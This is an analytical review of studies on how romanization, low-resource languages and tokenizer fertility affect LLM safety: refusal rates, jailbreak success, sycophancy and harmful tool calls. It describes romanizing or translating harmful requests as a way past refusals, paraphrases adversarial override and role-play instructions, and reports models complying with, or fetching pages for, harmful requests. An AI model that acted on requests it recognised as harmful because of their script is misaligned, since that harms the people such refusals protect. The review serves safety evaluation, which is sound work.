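Basic Latin letters take fewer bytes than Cyrillic ones, so romanization (writing a language in Latin letters) seems likely to save tokens for a language written in Cyrillic. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested this on 2.79 million Ukrainian word forms with three official romanization systems. The table gives the change in token count relative to Cyrillic.

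| Romanization system | o200k | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Mistral Small | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport spelling | +2.4% | +9.5% | +5.8% | +2.4% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| National standard, accented letters | +10.8% | +19.0% | +15.5% | +10.4% | +12.0% | +7.6% |
| National standard, letter pairs | +10.2% | +17.5% | +13.8% | +9.4% | +11.6% | +4.0% |

Passport spelling raised the token count on five of the six tokenizers, and the other two systems raised it on all six. The increase was largest for Llama 4, which needs the fewest tokens for ordinary Ukrainian, and smallest for Grok, which needs the most. A tokenizer with tokens for many Ukrainian words in Cyrillic can't use them when the script changes, so its count can rise more. The percentages could differ for running text, because a list of word forms gives rare words the same weight as common ones.

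Dobrovolskyi also used the o200k tokenizer to compare Cyrillic and Latin text in five languages. Ukrainian and Kazakh needed fewer tokens in Cyrillic, while Serbian, Azerbaijani and Moldovan needed fewer in Latin. In each language, the script that needed fewer tokens was the one he judged to be dominant on the web, though he did not measure this.

In his own tokenizers, the training text strongly affected the number of tokens per word. A tokenizer with 100,000 vocabulary entries, trained only on English, used 11.89 tokens per Ukrainian word. When 10% of the training text was Ukrainian, the figure fell to 2.37. A tokenizer trained only on Ukrainian used 2.00 tokens per Ukrainian word and 2.34 per English word, even though each Cyrillic letter takes one more byte than an English letter.

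Romanization can have the opposite effect where a tokenizer has learned little of the native script. *Scripts Through Time*, a survey by Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026), cites two- to fourfold reductions in fertility. The survey also describes two ways romanization can harm understanding. Chinese loses information because many characters share a sound, and Mingrelian, a relative of Georgian, loses its visible connection to the Georgian text in a model's training data.

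Romanizing harmful requests in a safety study may therefore raise or lower the token count, depending on the language and the tokenizer. Either way, it usually makes the text less familiar to the model.

### Three safety results that disagree

*Minionese* tested 385 harmful requests in 18 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B. Romanization raised Llama's compliance rate for Hindi from 15% to 99% and Aya's for Korean from 14% to 98%. Llama also complied with 97% of romanized Chinese requests. In other languages the rate fell to near zero. Aya and Qwen, for example, complied with 0% of the requests in Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic.

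*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found the reverse in 12 South Asian languages and 12 models. Jailbreak success, the share of adversarial prompts that get past a model's refusals, averaged 0.755 in native scripts, 0.416 in romanized text and 0.488 in text that mixed the two. Romanization lowered it in every language, by between 0.23 in Tamil and 0.43 in Urdu.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often four commercial models passed a harmful request on to a tool that retrieves a web page. Romanization raised the average rate from 43.4% to 69.7% for Hindi and from 43.9% to 74.4% for Chinese. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was about 7 percentage points in both languages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 42.5 points in Hindi and 57.4 in Chinese.

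Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts, and especially from how it counts a request that the model has misread.

| Study | Prompts | Outcome counted | Likely result of a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minionese* | Harmful requests | Any response not classified as a refusal | Counts as compliance |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Harmless tasks in adversarial instructions | A declared decision to comply, in a required format | Counts as a failed jailbreak |
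| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful requests with a web address | A call to the retrieval tool | Probably counts as a call |

If models processed romanized text less accurately, the compliance rate in *Minionese* would rise, jailbreak success in *IndicJR* would fall, and the models would call the retrieval tool more often. All three results could therefore occur without any change in how often a model helps with requests it identifies as harmful.

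### Misunderstandings counted as compliance

*Minionese* counted a response as compliance unless WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled it a refusal. It first removed responses that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but almost none were. A fluent answer to the wrong question passes that filter and is not a refusal, so it counts as compliance.

Such answers are common. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, gave ten open models 200 harmful requests in Arabic and Hindi, in native and Latin script. The Latin versions were Arabizi, the informal spelling that Arabic speakers use online, and ITRANS, a fixed scheme for converting Devanagari to plain Latin characters. A language model then sorted the responses into four groups, ignoring whether they were harmful. These are the averages over the ten models:

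| Written form | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |

Romanization removed most refusals, but off-topic text replaced nearly all of them. Llama-3.1-8B, which *Minionese* also tested, refused 90% of the requests in Devanagari and 9% of those romanized with ITRANS. Counting every other response as compliance would give a compliance rate of 91% for ITRANS, close to the 99% in *Minionese*, but only about 25% of Llama's responses were on topic.

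A second judge checked the on-topic responses for specific, usable harmful content and found it for at most 4.5% of the requests in any combination of model and rewritten form. Bin Safi stopped the responses at 96 tokens, which could have missed harmful content that came later, but a smaller test with 256 tokens gave a similar maximum of 4.0%. Models that read romanized text better may be more dangerous. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model tested, gave on-topic answers to 14.0% of Arabizi requests, the highest share among the ten models.

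The near-zero rates in *Minionese* are harder to explain. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so romanization can remove little more than accents. Yet Qwen complied with 90% of the requests translated into Scottish Gaelic and 0% of the romanized ones. The reported differences from an English baseline, −44 points for Scottish Gaelic and −38 for Yoruba, are also inconsistent if both rates are 0% and the baseline is the same. *Minionese* concludes from the contrast between languages that script, not the amount of training data, determines vulnerability to romanization, but these figures are too doubtful to support that.

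*Minionese* does not report token counts for the two scripts, but its Hindi and Chinese results allow a rough inference about their effect. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 2.63 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so romanizing Hindi may lower the count. Romanizing Chinese probably raises it, because the romanized Chinese in *Minionese* has a space after every syllable. Each syllable therefore takes at least one token, whereas a single token can cover a two-character Chinese word. If the counts did move in opposite directions, a higher token count could not explain the near-100% rates in both languages, but unfamiliar text could.

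### Harmless tasks and a required answer format

The 0.755 and 0.416 in *IndicJR* come from tests on harmless Wikipedia passages, so they do not measure compliance with harmful requests. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped the passages in adversarial instructions, such as a demand to ignore earlier rules or to play a role. The model had to answer in a fixed format, with a field stating whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. A decision to comply counted as a successful jailbreak. If the model broke the format, the scoring program recorded an abstention, which counted as a failure.

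A lower score for romanized text therefore means that models less often declared compliance with a harmless task. They might have recognized the adversarial instructions more easily, but they might also have misunderstood the task or made formatting mistakes. The script comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Results from the rest of the benchmark suggest that the format causes many refusals. When the format was required, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks even without adversarial instructions, but it refused none when it could answer freely. Without the format, jailbreak success was above 0.93 for every model, so the models showed almost no resistance that a change of script could affect.

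Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop partly to tokenization and report correlations of about 0.28 to 0.32 in size. Those figures are for other properties of the text:

| Property of the text | Correlation with the change in success, romanized | Correlation with the change in success, mixed scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Latin letters | +0.310 | +0.318 |
| Bytes per character | −0.317 | −0.289 |
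| Tokens per character | +0.093 | +0.097 |

Bytes per character depends on the text encoding and would be the same with any tokenizer. Tokens per character is the closest measure of fragmentation, but its correlation of 0.093 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlation is also positive, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Romanization lowered success on average, so texts with more tokens per character tended to have slightly smaller drops. The measure may not even reflect the models' tokenizers, because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give prompt lengths in words separated by spaces. If they counted tokens the same way here, the correlation has nothing to do with subword tokens.

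In their results, success fell by 0.59 for Cohere's Command-A and by 0.44 for xAI's Grok-3, both hosted, but by only 0.015 for the open-weight Qwen 1.5. These figures don't fit their suggestion that open-weight models lose more because of fragmentation while hosted models barely change.

### Requests passed to a retrieval tool

The romanization test by Nawal and colleagues does use harmful requests. Each came with the address of a web page, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page without having seen its contents. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, since the model can still refuse afterwards. In the main experiment, the models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests, so a model that misses the harm in a romanized request will probably fetch the page too.

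Testing whether that happened would also require romanized harmless requests and a check of whether the models understood the romanized text. Nawal and colleagues ran such checks for native scripts, but their romanization results cover only harmful requests. The results do rule out one simple explanation, that models fetch more pages for Hindi and Chinese requests merely because those requests are in non-Latin scripts, since the same requests led to even more tool calls when written in Latin letters.

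To test the tokenizer's role, the study compared bytes per character with the rate of tool calls in seven languages and found almost no correlation (r = −0.16). This does not rule out an effect of tokenization. Igbo, for example, uses nearly as few bytes per character as English, but a tokenizer can still split its words into many tokens if they are missing from the vocabulary. Seven languages are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Comparing token counts for the native and romanized requests would have been a more direct test.

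### Bangla prompts in two scripts

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) scored six models on both compliance and comprehension, using the same Bangla prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters. Two language models judged each response, and another settled disagreements. Average compliance with harmful requests hardly changed, from 35.8% to 34.0%, but compliance rose for some models and fell for others. The last two columns show how often a model responded appropriately to offensive prompts that did not ask for harmful help, where a useful answer was expected.

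| Model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, romanized | Appropriate answers, Bangla script | Appropriate answers, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
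| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM complied with far fewer harmful requests after romanization, but they also stopped giving useful answers, which suggests they could no longer read the prompts. The four models that still answered well complied with harmful requests 3 to 9 percentage points more often. For models that can read romanized Bangla, the change of script seems to weaken refusals, though by much less than the figures in *Minionese* suggest. A translation model produced the romanized prompts and nobody checked them by hand, so errors in them could account for some of the difference.

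Kabir and colleagues provide evidence about training data with the tokenizer held fixed, though they do not report token counts either. They trained a small classifier to sort prompts into four levels of severity. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each level equal weight.

| Training prompts | Score on Bangla script | Score on romanized Bangla |
|---|---|---|
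| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| Both scripts and mixed-language text | 87.8 | 84.4 |

With the same tokenizer in all three cases, adding safety examples in the missing script was enough to close most of the gap. The underlying model had also seen transliterated text in pretraining, so familiarity with a script was not enough for a safety skill to transfer to it. The model tested was a classifier, and a chat model's refusals may transfer differently.

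### Where the harm signal is lost

*Minionese* proposes that refusals can fail at two points. The model may represent a request as harmful, but with too little of that signal along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Or the representation of harm may break down earlier, so the refusal mechanism has nothing to respond to. *Minionese* attributes the loss of refusals in romanized Korean, Chinese and similar cases to this earlier breakdown.

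The evidence for the two kinds of failure comes from activations at the last token before the response. For languages with moderate or large amounts of training data, including Hindi and Swahili, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUC of at least 0.85. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards chance in the later layers. *Minionese* also compared the directions that encode harm in each language with those in English. The angle between them was 40 to 65 degrees for the languages with the most data and 85 to 90 degrees for those with the least, where 90 means the directions are unrelated.

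All of these measurements used ordinary translations in their usual scripts. The early breakdown under romanization is therefore inferred from compliance rates, which also include misunderstandings. *Minionese* acknowledges that its account is correlational, because the study did not alter activations to test whether they cause the failures.

Bin Safi tested whether models can recover the meaning of romanized requests. In one test, a model read a romanized request and chose its meaning from four similar English descriptions. Five models chose correctly 47.0% to 75.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another, five of six models converted ITRANS back to Devanagari with more than 97% character accuracy. Models can thus recover much of the meaning when a task requires it. *Script Gap* (2025) reports a similar result outside refusal tests. Models reasoning about romanized health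 queries named the patient's symptoms but still judged the urgency less reliably, with an average performance drop of 8.6%.

These results are evidence against the models completely losing the text's meaning, but they don't show whether the models represent the harm when they answer normally. A multiple-choice question, unlike an ordinary request, prompts the models to work out what the text means. Even among the requests whose meaning they identified, the models refused only 18%.

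Refusals often returned when the model first converted the request to the request's usual script and then answered the converted version. Bin Safi tried this with five models and three kinds of rewriting, the third of which was English with digits in place of some letters. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations. For ITRANS Hindi, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for the original Devanagari. The conversion restores both the usual tokens and the familiar spelling, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

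Models seem to use the same refusal mechanism when text is romanized, as *Minionese* proposes. Bin Safi tested this on three Gemma models that refused enough Arabizi requests. Removing the refusal direction computed from Arabic script turned 45% to 100% of those refusals into compliance, while removing a random direction had no effect. Romanized requests did, however, trigger the mechanism less often than requests in Arabic script.

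### Serbian as a closer control

Serbian offers a better chance of separating the effects of tokenization from those of familiarity. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) notes that Serbian speakers use Latin and Cyrillic about equally in everyday life, and that a tokenizer produces entirely different token sequences for the same text in each script. Conversion between the scripts follows fixed rules, so it avoids the ambiguity of Arabizi and romanized Chinese.

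*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared 300 Serbian sentences, each written in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Cyrillic took about 2.3 tokens per word and Latin about 2.0. The study measured how much the active internal features overlapped between the two versions of each sentence, and concluded that the difference in token count did not meaningfully affect the patterns it found. It did not measure refusals, and no one appears to have published a test of harmful requests in both Serbian scripts.

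Even that test would be limited, because models may still know one script better. Everyday use may be balanced, but Dobrovolskyi classes the Serbian web as mainly Latin. A 15% difference in tokens is also much smaller than the token premiums of Khmer or Amharic. Equal refusal rates would show that a model can apply its safety training to a different set of tokens, but not that it can do so when the tokenizer splits a request into several times as many tokens.

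## Statistical comparisons of token counts and safety across languages

Unlike Serbian, most languages have only one script in wide use, so researchers covering dozens of languages have to compare finished models statistically. They measure how finely each tokenizer splits each language and check whether models behave worse in languages that are split more finely. These comparisons don't change the models or the text, so other differences between the languages, especially the amount of training data, can produce the same pattern.

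### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Shah and colleagues make the strongest published claim that fertility drives safety failures. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts or the risk of harm, in six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each test item has an opinionated prompt and two fixed replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines. A program computes the log-probability the model assigns to each reply, averages it over the reply's tokens, and counts the item as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher average. Because the models don't generate any text, no one has to judge free text in languages that they write badly.

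The test used 150 items on each of 33 topics in 38 languages, or 1,128,600 items over the six models. It sorted the languages into three tiers. Nineteen are high-resource and fourteen low-resource. The other five, Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, are called zero-shot because they are almost absent from instruction-tuning data. These are the sycophancy rates:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
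|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. In the low-resource tier, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model specialized in Indian languages, did about as well as in the high-resource tier. Eleven of the fourteen low-resource languages are South Asian, and Shah and colleagues write that both models have tokenizers built for Indian scripts. They say fertility rises again in the zero-shot languages. There, Gemma 3's sycophancy rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than in the high-resource tier, and Sarvam-M's was 36.4 points higher.

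Shah and colleagues also report that fertility correlates strongly with sycophancy in the general-purpose models but not in the two specialized ones. They chart these correlations but give no coefficients in the text. They call the contrast "causal evidence that safety alignment is intrinsically bound to vocabulary coverage", but elsewhere in the same work they name training data coverage as the decisive variable.

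### Guessing and repetition in the forced choice

The zero-shot rates average 48% across the six models, up from the high-resource average of 27%. A model that could not read the replies and chose at random would score 50%, so much of the increase could come from models being unable to tell the two replies apart, not from models becoming more agreeable.

The results by topic fit this explanation. Four of the 33 topics are safety-critical, such as illegal activities and substance use. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was nearly the same for these as for neutral topics such as entertainment. For Mistral, it was 28.8 points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on the topics where it matters most. But a model that can't follow the language would also do equally badly on every topic.

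Several models favoured the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models must be biased towards that reply. They may be more agreeable in these languages, but the wording of the replies could also cause the bias. In all three English examples in the paper, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's words. A model can predict a repeated word even in a language it was barely trained on, so repetition could favour the agreeing reply most in the languages with the least training data.

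Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can also distort the result. If a tokenizer multiplies both replies' token counts by the same factor, it divides both averages by that factor and the choice stays the same. If the factors differ, the choice can reverse. Suppose the agreeing reply has a total log-probability of −60 and the other reply −54. With 30 and 25 tokens, the averages are −2.00 and −2.16, so the model counts as sycophantic. With 90 and 100 tokens, they are −0.67 and −0.54, so it does not. The distortion could go in either direction in a given language, and Shah and colleagues do not report the token counts of the two replies.

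The tiers also differ in how their text was translated. The translation model NLLB produced the text for 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and two of the five zero-shot languages, but for none of the high-resource ones. Two volunteers per language reviewed the translations. The reported 90.2% is how often the two volunteers gave the same rating, not the share of translations they found adequate.

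### Fertility alongside resource tier

Shah and colleagues count fertility per space-separated word, which inflates the values for languages written without spaces between words. These include Khmer, Lao and Burmese in the zero-shot tier and Chinese, Japanese and Thai in the high-resource tier. The correlation uses ranks, so the inflation probably has little effect on Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which would rank near the top by any measure of how finely text is split. But it moves Chinese far above its proper rank. The faulty measure could therefore have weakened the correlation as easily as strengthened it, and the size of the correlation means little without corrected figures.

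More importantly, the correlation does not account for resource tier. Tier alone explains between 32% and 72% of the variation in sycophancy between languages, depending on the model. If tier also explained half of the variation in fertility, it could by itself produce a correlation between fertility and sycophancy as high as 0.40 for Llama and 0.58 for Mistral. The million test items don't help here, because each model contributes only 38 points to the correlation, one per language.

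Shah and colleagues fit a regression that includes tier, but they added language family and script to it instead of fertility. R², the share of variation that a regression explains, rose by 0.175 to 0.312. They call this increase massive and attribute it partly to fragmented text in uncovered scripts, but adding that many terms raises R² even if none of them matters.

The size of the chance effect follows from counting. Thirty-eight languages have 37 independent differences to explain, and tier uses two, which leaves 35. Ten families and eighteen scripts require 26 more terms. Three of these are redundant. For example, each of the four Dravidian languages has its own script, so the script terms already cover the family. That leaves 23 new terms. A term with no real connection to sycophancy accounts on average for 1/35 of the variation that tier leaves unexplained, so

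expected rise in R² by chance = (1 − R² for tier alone) × 23/35

| Model | R², tier alone | R², with family and script | Actual rise | Rise expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.286 | 0.444 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.175 | 0.256 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.312 | 0.438 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.266 | 0.342 |
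| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.189 | 0.187 |

For every model, the actual rise is about equal to or below the chance level. The calculation assumes that each family and script had its own term. If Shah and colleagues merged some of them, the chance level would be lower and part of the rise could be real.

Thirteen of the eighteen scripts are each used by only one language in the sample, so a model term for one of these scripts can fit that language's rate exactly. The finding that the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts predict high sycophancy therefore adds little to the fact that these three languages had high rates.

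### Specialized models and a comparison within one language

The results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 do not isolate the effect of the tokenizer either. A developer who designs a vocabulary for Indian languages will usually also train the model on more text in them. Shah and colleagues credit the two models' low rates to "specialized multilingual alignment" as well as to their tokenizers. Developers also often build specialized models by further training an existing model and keeping its tokenizer. If Sarvam-M was made that way, its low rates in Indian languages would be evidence for the effect of training data but not of the tokenizer.

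Because a language's token premium varies between models, a better analysis of the same test results could check whether a model does worse than its own average in the languages that its tokenizer splits more finely than other tokenizers do. This would control for the amount of public text in each language, which is the same for all models, but not for how much of that text each developer used.

Serval measured a Khmer premium of 8.50 for Llama 3's tokenizer and 2.43 for Gemma 3's. If fertility were the main cause, Llama should do much worse than Gemma in the zero-shot tier. But Llama's rate there was lower, at 35.2% against Gemma's 39.2%, and its increase over the high-resource tier was also smaller. These published averages are only weak evidence against fertility as the main cause, because Khmer is just one of the tier's five languages and the two models differ in many other ways.

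### A check for unknown tokens in Indian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, come closer to saying that the tokenizer is not the cause. They tested ten models on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, which native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The responses to all 12 translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict standard, because even if each response independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would receive it only about 12% of the time.

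Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested whether tokenizers caused the inconsistency by running 5,000 of the prompts through the tokenizers of two older language models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. They found that both tokenizers could represent every word, and concluded that gaps in script coverage are unlikely to explain the differences between languages.

This check could not have found an effect of fertility, the average number of tokens per word. None of the ten tested models uses either tokenizer. The two tokenizers average 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word on these prompts, close to other tokenizers' rates for English or Italian, whereas some current models split Hindi into several times as many tokens as English. The check also tested only for unknown tokens, which byte-level tokenizers never produce, however finely they split a text. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri note that tokenizers still differ in how finely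 they split the prompts, but they did not compare those differences with the safety labels.

The labels would have made such a comparison difficult anyway. GPT-4o's instructions defined factually incorrect responses as unsafe, so a model could be rated unsafe because it handled a language poorly. Weak models also erred in the opposite direction. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and 53.8% of Qwen1.5-7B's responses in Odia were ambiguous.

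### Harmful requests passed to a retrieval tool

In the main page-retrieval experiment by Nawal and colleagues, ten models received 296 harmful requests. The system prompt, the tool description and the page stayed in English, and only the request changed language. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in the six other languages. The average over the other languages was higher than the English rate for every model. These are the rates for the four commercial models, all of which newer versions have since replaced:

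| Request language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.3% | 49.2% | 39.5% | 46.3% |
| Chinese | 23.6% | 44.1% | 43.9% | 64.2% |
| Hindi | 24.7% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 64.9% |
| Swahili | 44.9% | 60.0% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Igbo | 77.4% | 79.3% | 48.0% | 88.5% |
| Lao | 57.1% | 57.8% | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Haitian Creole | 73.6% | 65.6% | 100.0% | 78.7% |

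The commercial models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so a general increase in tool calls does not explain the decline. The gap between the fetch rates for harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 percentage points in English to 22.0 in Igbo. In the four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it shrank from 35.5 to 1.4.

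The commercial models also gave harmful answers more often in other languages than in English. They fetched the page and then answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4o, for 17.7% of the English requests and 28.2% to 55.3% of the others, depending on the language. When the request included no address and the model had to choose a page itself, the average rate of tool calls was also higher in the other languages, at 23.9% to 57.9% compared with 14.9% in English.

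Some of the increase comes from changes in wording. In a strict check by another model, only 74% of the Igbo translations fully preserved the meaning and the harmful intent. Counting only the Igbo requests that passed every check reduced the ten models' average increase over English from 27.5 to 23.3 points.

Nawal and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before giving them to the commercial models:

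| Original language | Harmful requests fetched, untranslated | Harmful requests fetched, after translation to English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39.1% | not applicable |
| Chinese | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Hindi | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Swahili | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Igbo | 73.3% | 50.0% |

The paper stresses that the rates stayed above the English rate, but for the two languages with little text, most of the increase disappeared. It fell from 34.2 to 10.9 points for Igbo and from 15.9 to 3.6 for Swahili. The remaining increase must come from changes in wording from two rounds of translation, since the models were reading ordinary English and neither the tokens nor the language was unfamiliar. The part that disappeared could reflect the tokens, the models' knowledge of the language, or both, because translation into English changes the tokens and the language at the same time.

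### Bytes per character and web text

To test the tokenizer's role, Nawal and colleagues correlated bytes per character with the rate of tool calls and found the near-zero correlation already described (r = −0.16). With only seven languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.67, which includes strong correlations in either direction. The test was therefore unlikely to detect a link, even if it had counted tokens.

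A strong enough correlation can be detected with only seven languages. Nawal and colleagues list the size of each language's section in mC4, a public collection of web text, which ranges from 2,733 billion tokens for English to 0.09 billion for Igbo. The models passed on more harmful requests in languages with less web text. The logarithm of section size has a correlation of −0.98 with the average increase in tool calls over English, and leaving English out does not weaken it.

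Lao and Haitian Creole come close to a controlled comparison. Both have very little text in mC4, 0.1 and 0.2 billion tokens respectively. Lao has its own script, with letters that take three bytes each, while Haitian Creole uses Latin letters, so tokenizers almost certainly split Lao much more finely. Four of the ten models fetched nearly every page in both languages, leaving no room for a difference. The other six averaged 60% in Lao and 63% in Haitian Creole. If finer splitting had a large effect of its own, the Lao rate should have been higher. A comparison of two languages cannot rule out a small effect, and models may have learned Lao better than the size of its web text suggests.

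### Refusal and incomprehension

A safety score that counts only harmful answers does not distinguish refusals from misunderstandings. Nawal and colleagues separated them in two ways. They gave each model the translated request without the tool and asked it to summarize the request in one English sentence. They also had a language model sort samples of the non-harmful answers into refusals, complaints about the language, and failures to produce a usable answer.

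The table combines the two tests. The last three columns show estimated shares of the answers that models gave after fetching a page. Complaints about the language count as refusals or failures, depending on their content. Borderline answers make up the rest. "Four languages" means Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Request language | Request understood | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
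|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion | English | 99.0% | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Open, 3–14 billion | Four languages | 32.0% | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Open, 27–31 billion | English | 99.7% | 56.0% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Open, 27–31 billion | Four languages | 78.7% | 62.8% | 24.6% | 9.5% |
| Commercial | English | 99.8% | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% |
| Commercial | Four languages | 87.6% | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% |

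In the small models, a smaller share of these answers was harmful in the four languages than in English, but the models failed more often and did not refuse more often. Many of their answers were still harmful even though they correctly interpreted only a third of the requests, probably because the English page already contained the harmful content and a model could repeat it without interpreting the request correctly. In the commercial models, the share of refusals fell by 15.5 points and failures barely rose, so misinterpretation explains little of the decline.

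A correlation between fertility and harmful answers could make finely split languages look safer or more dangerous, depending on the models in the sample and on whether the rate covers all requests or only those that led the model to fetch a page. Among answers given after a fetch, the harmful share was lower for Igbo and Lao than for English in the small models, but higher in the commercial models. As a share of all requests, harmful answers rose in the small models too, from 32.3% in English to 46.7% in Igbo and 45.4% in Lao, because these models fetched many more pages in those two languages.

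Comprehension also does not depend only on how finely the tokenizer splits the text. The commercial models understood 94.7% of the Lao requests but only 73.5% of the Igbo ones, although Igbo uses mostly Latin letters.

The models sometimes acted on requests that they could understand and recognize as harmful. In the summary test, they also had to say whether each request was harmful. GPT-4.1 labelled 92.2% of the Igbo requests as harmful, yet it fetched the page for 88.5% of them in the main experiment. In English, it labelled 99.7% as harmful and fetched the page for 46.3%. GPT-4.1 therefore had the information it needed to refuse in Igbo, at least when a prompt asked for it. Similarly, Aziz, Hanif and Koto found that harmfulness can still be read from a model's activations in low-resource languages.

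Another experiment gave commercial models an English request and a page in another language, and varied only whether they had to answer in English or in the language of the page. Across Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, 50.3% of the English answers were harmful, compared with 57.4% of the answers in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, where a large drop for GPT-4.1 offset increases in the other models. In Chinese, the share of refusals fell by 7.8 points. Small tokens in the answer are unlikely to be the cause, because most current tokenizers need only slightly more tokens for Chinese than for English. A simpler explanation would be that safety training included few Chinese answers, but developers do not publish enough about their data to test this.

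### Token counts and accuracy

Researchers have more often compared token counts with accuracy than with safety. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on five subjects from a multiple-choice exam translated into 16 African languages. For each combination of model and subject, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility (tokens per word). All 50 lines sloped downwards, 24 significantly, and 12 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

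The 50 lines are far from independent because they use the same languages and largely the same questions. The published statistics correspond to 17 data points per line instead of 16. If the extra one is English or French, it would pull the line strongly downwards, because the models score on average 24 to 30 points higher in those languages than in the African ones.

Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data. Two of the models they tested, DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, share a tokenizer, so every language has the same fertility in both. V3 averaged 54.0% accuracy in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1%, and the gap to English shrank from 34.4 to 22.9 points. High fertility therefore does not set a fixed limit on accuracy. Shah and colleagues claim that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits how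 safe a model can be in a language, but they did not train any models to test this.

Newer commercial models show a weaker relationship over a narrower range. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested Claude and GPT models on 25 questions from an international school test, using the official translations in 43 languages. Accuracy was lower in languages that cost more to process, with correlations of −0.484 for Claude and −0.339 for GPT. Cost includes the tokens a model writes while reasoning as well as those in the question. A model may reason for longer when a question is harder for it in some language, so difficulty unrelated to the tokenizer could both lower accuracy and raise cost.

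At the highest reasoning setting, Claude averaged 96.6% and answered every question correctly in Georgian and Hebrew, which each have their own script. Its lowest score was 88.0%, in Greek, which is three wrong answers out of 25, so problems with a few translations could account for it. The languages tested are also ones in which countries run a school test, and few of them have as little text as Lao or Igbo.

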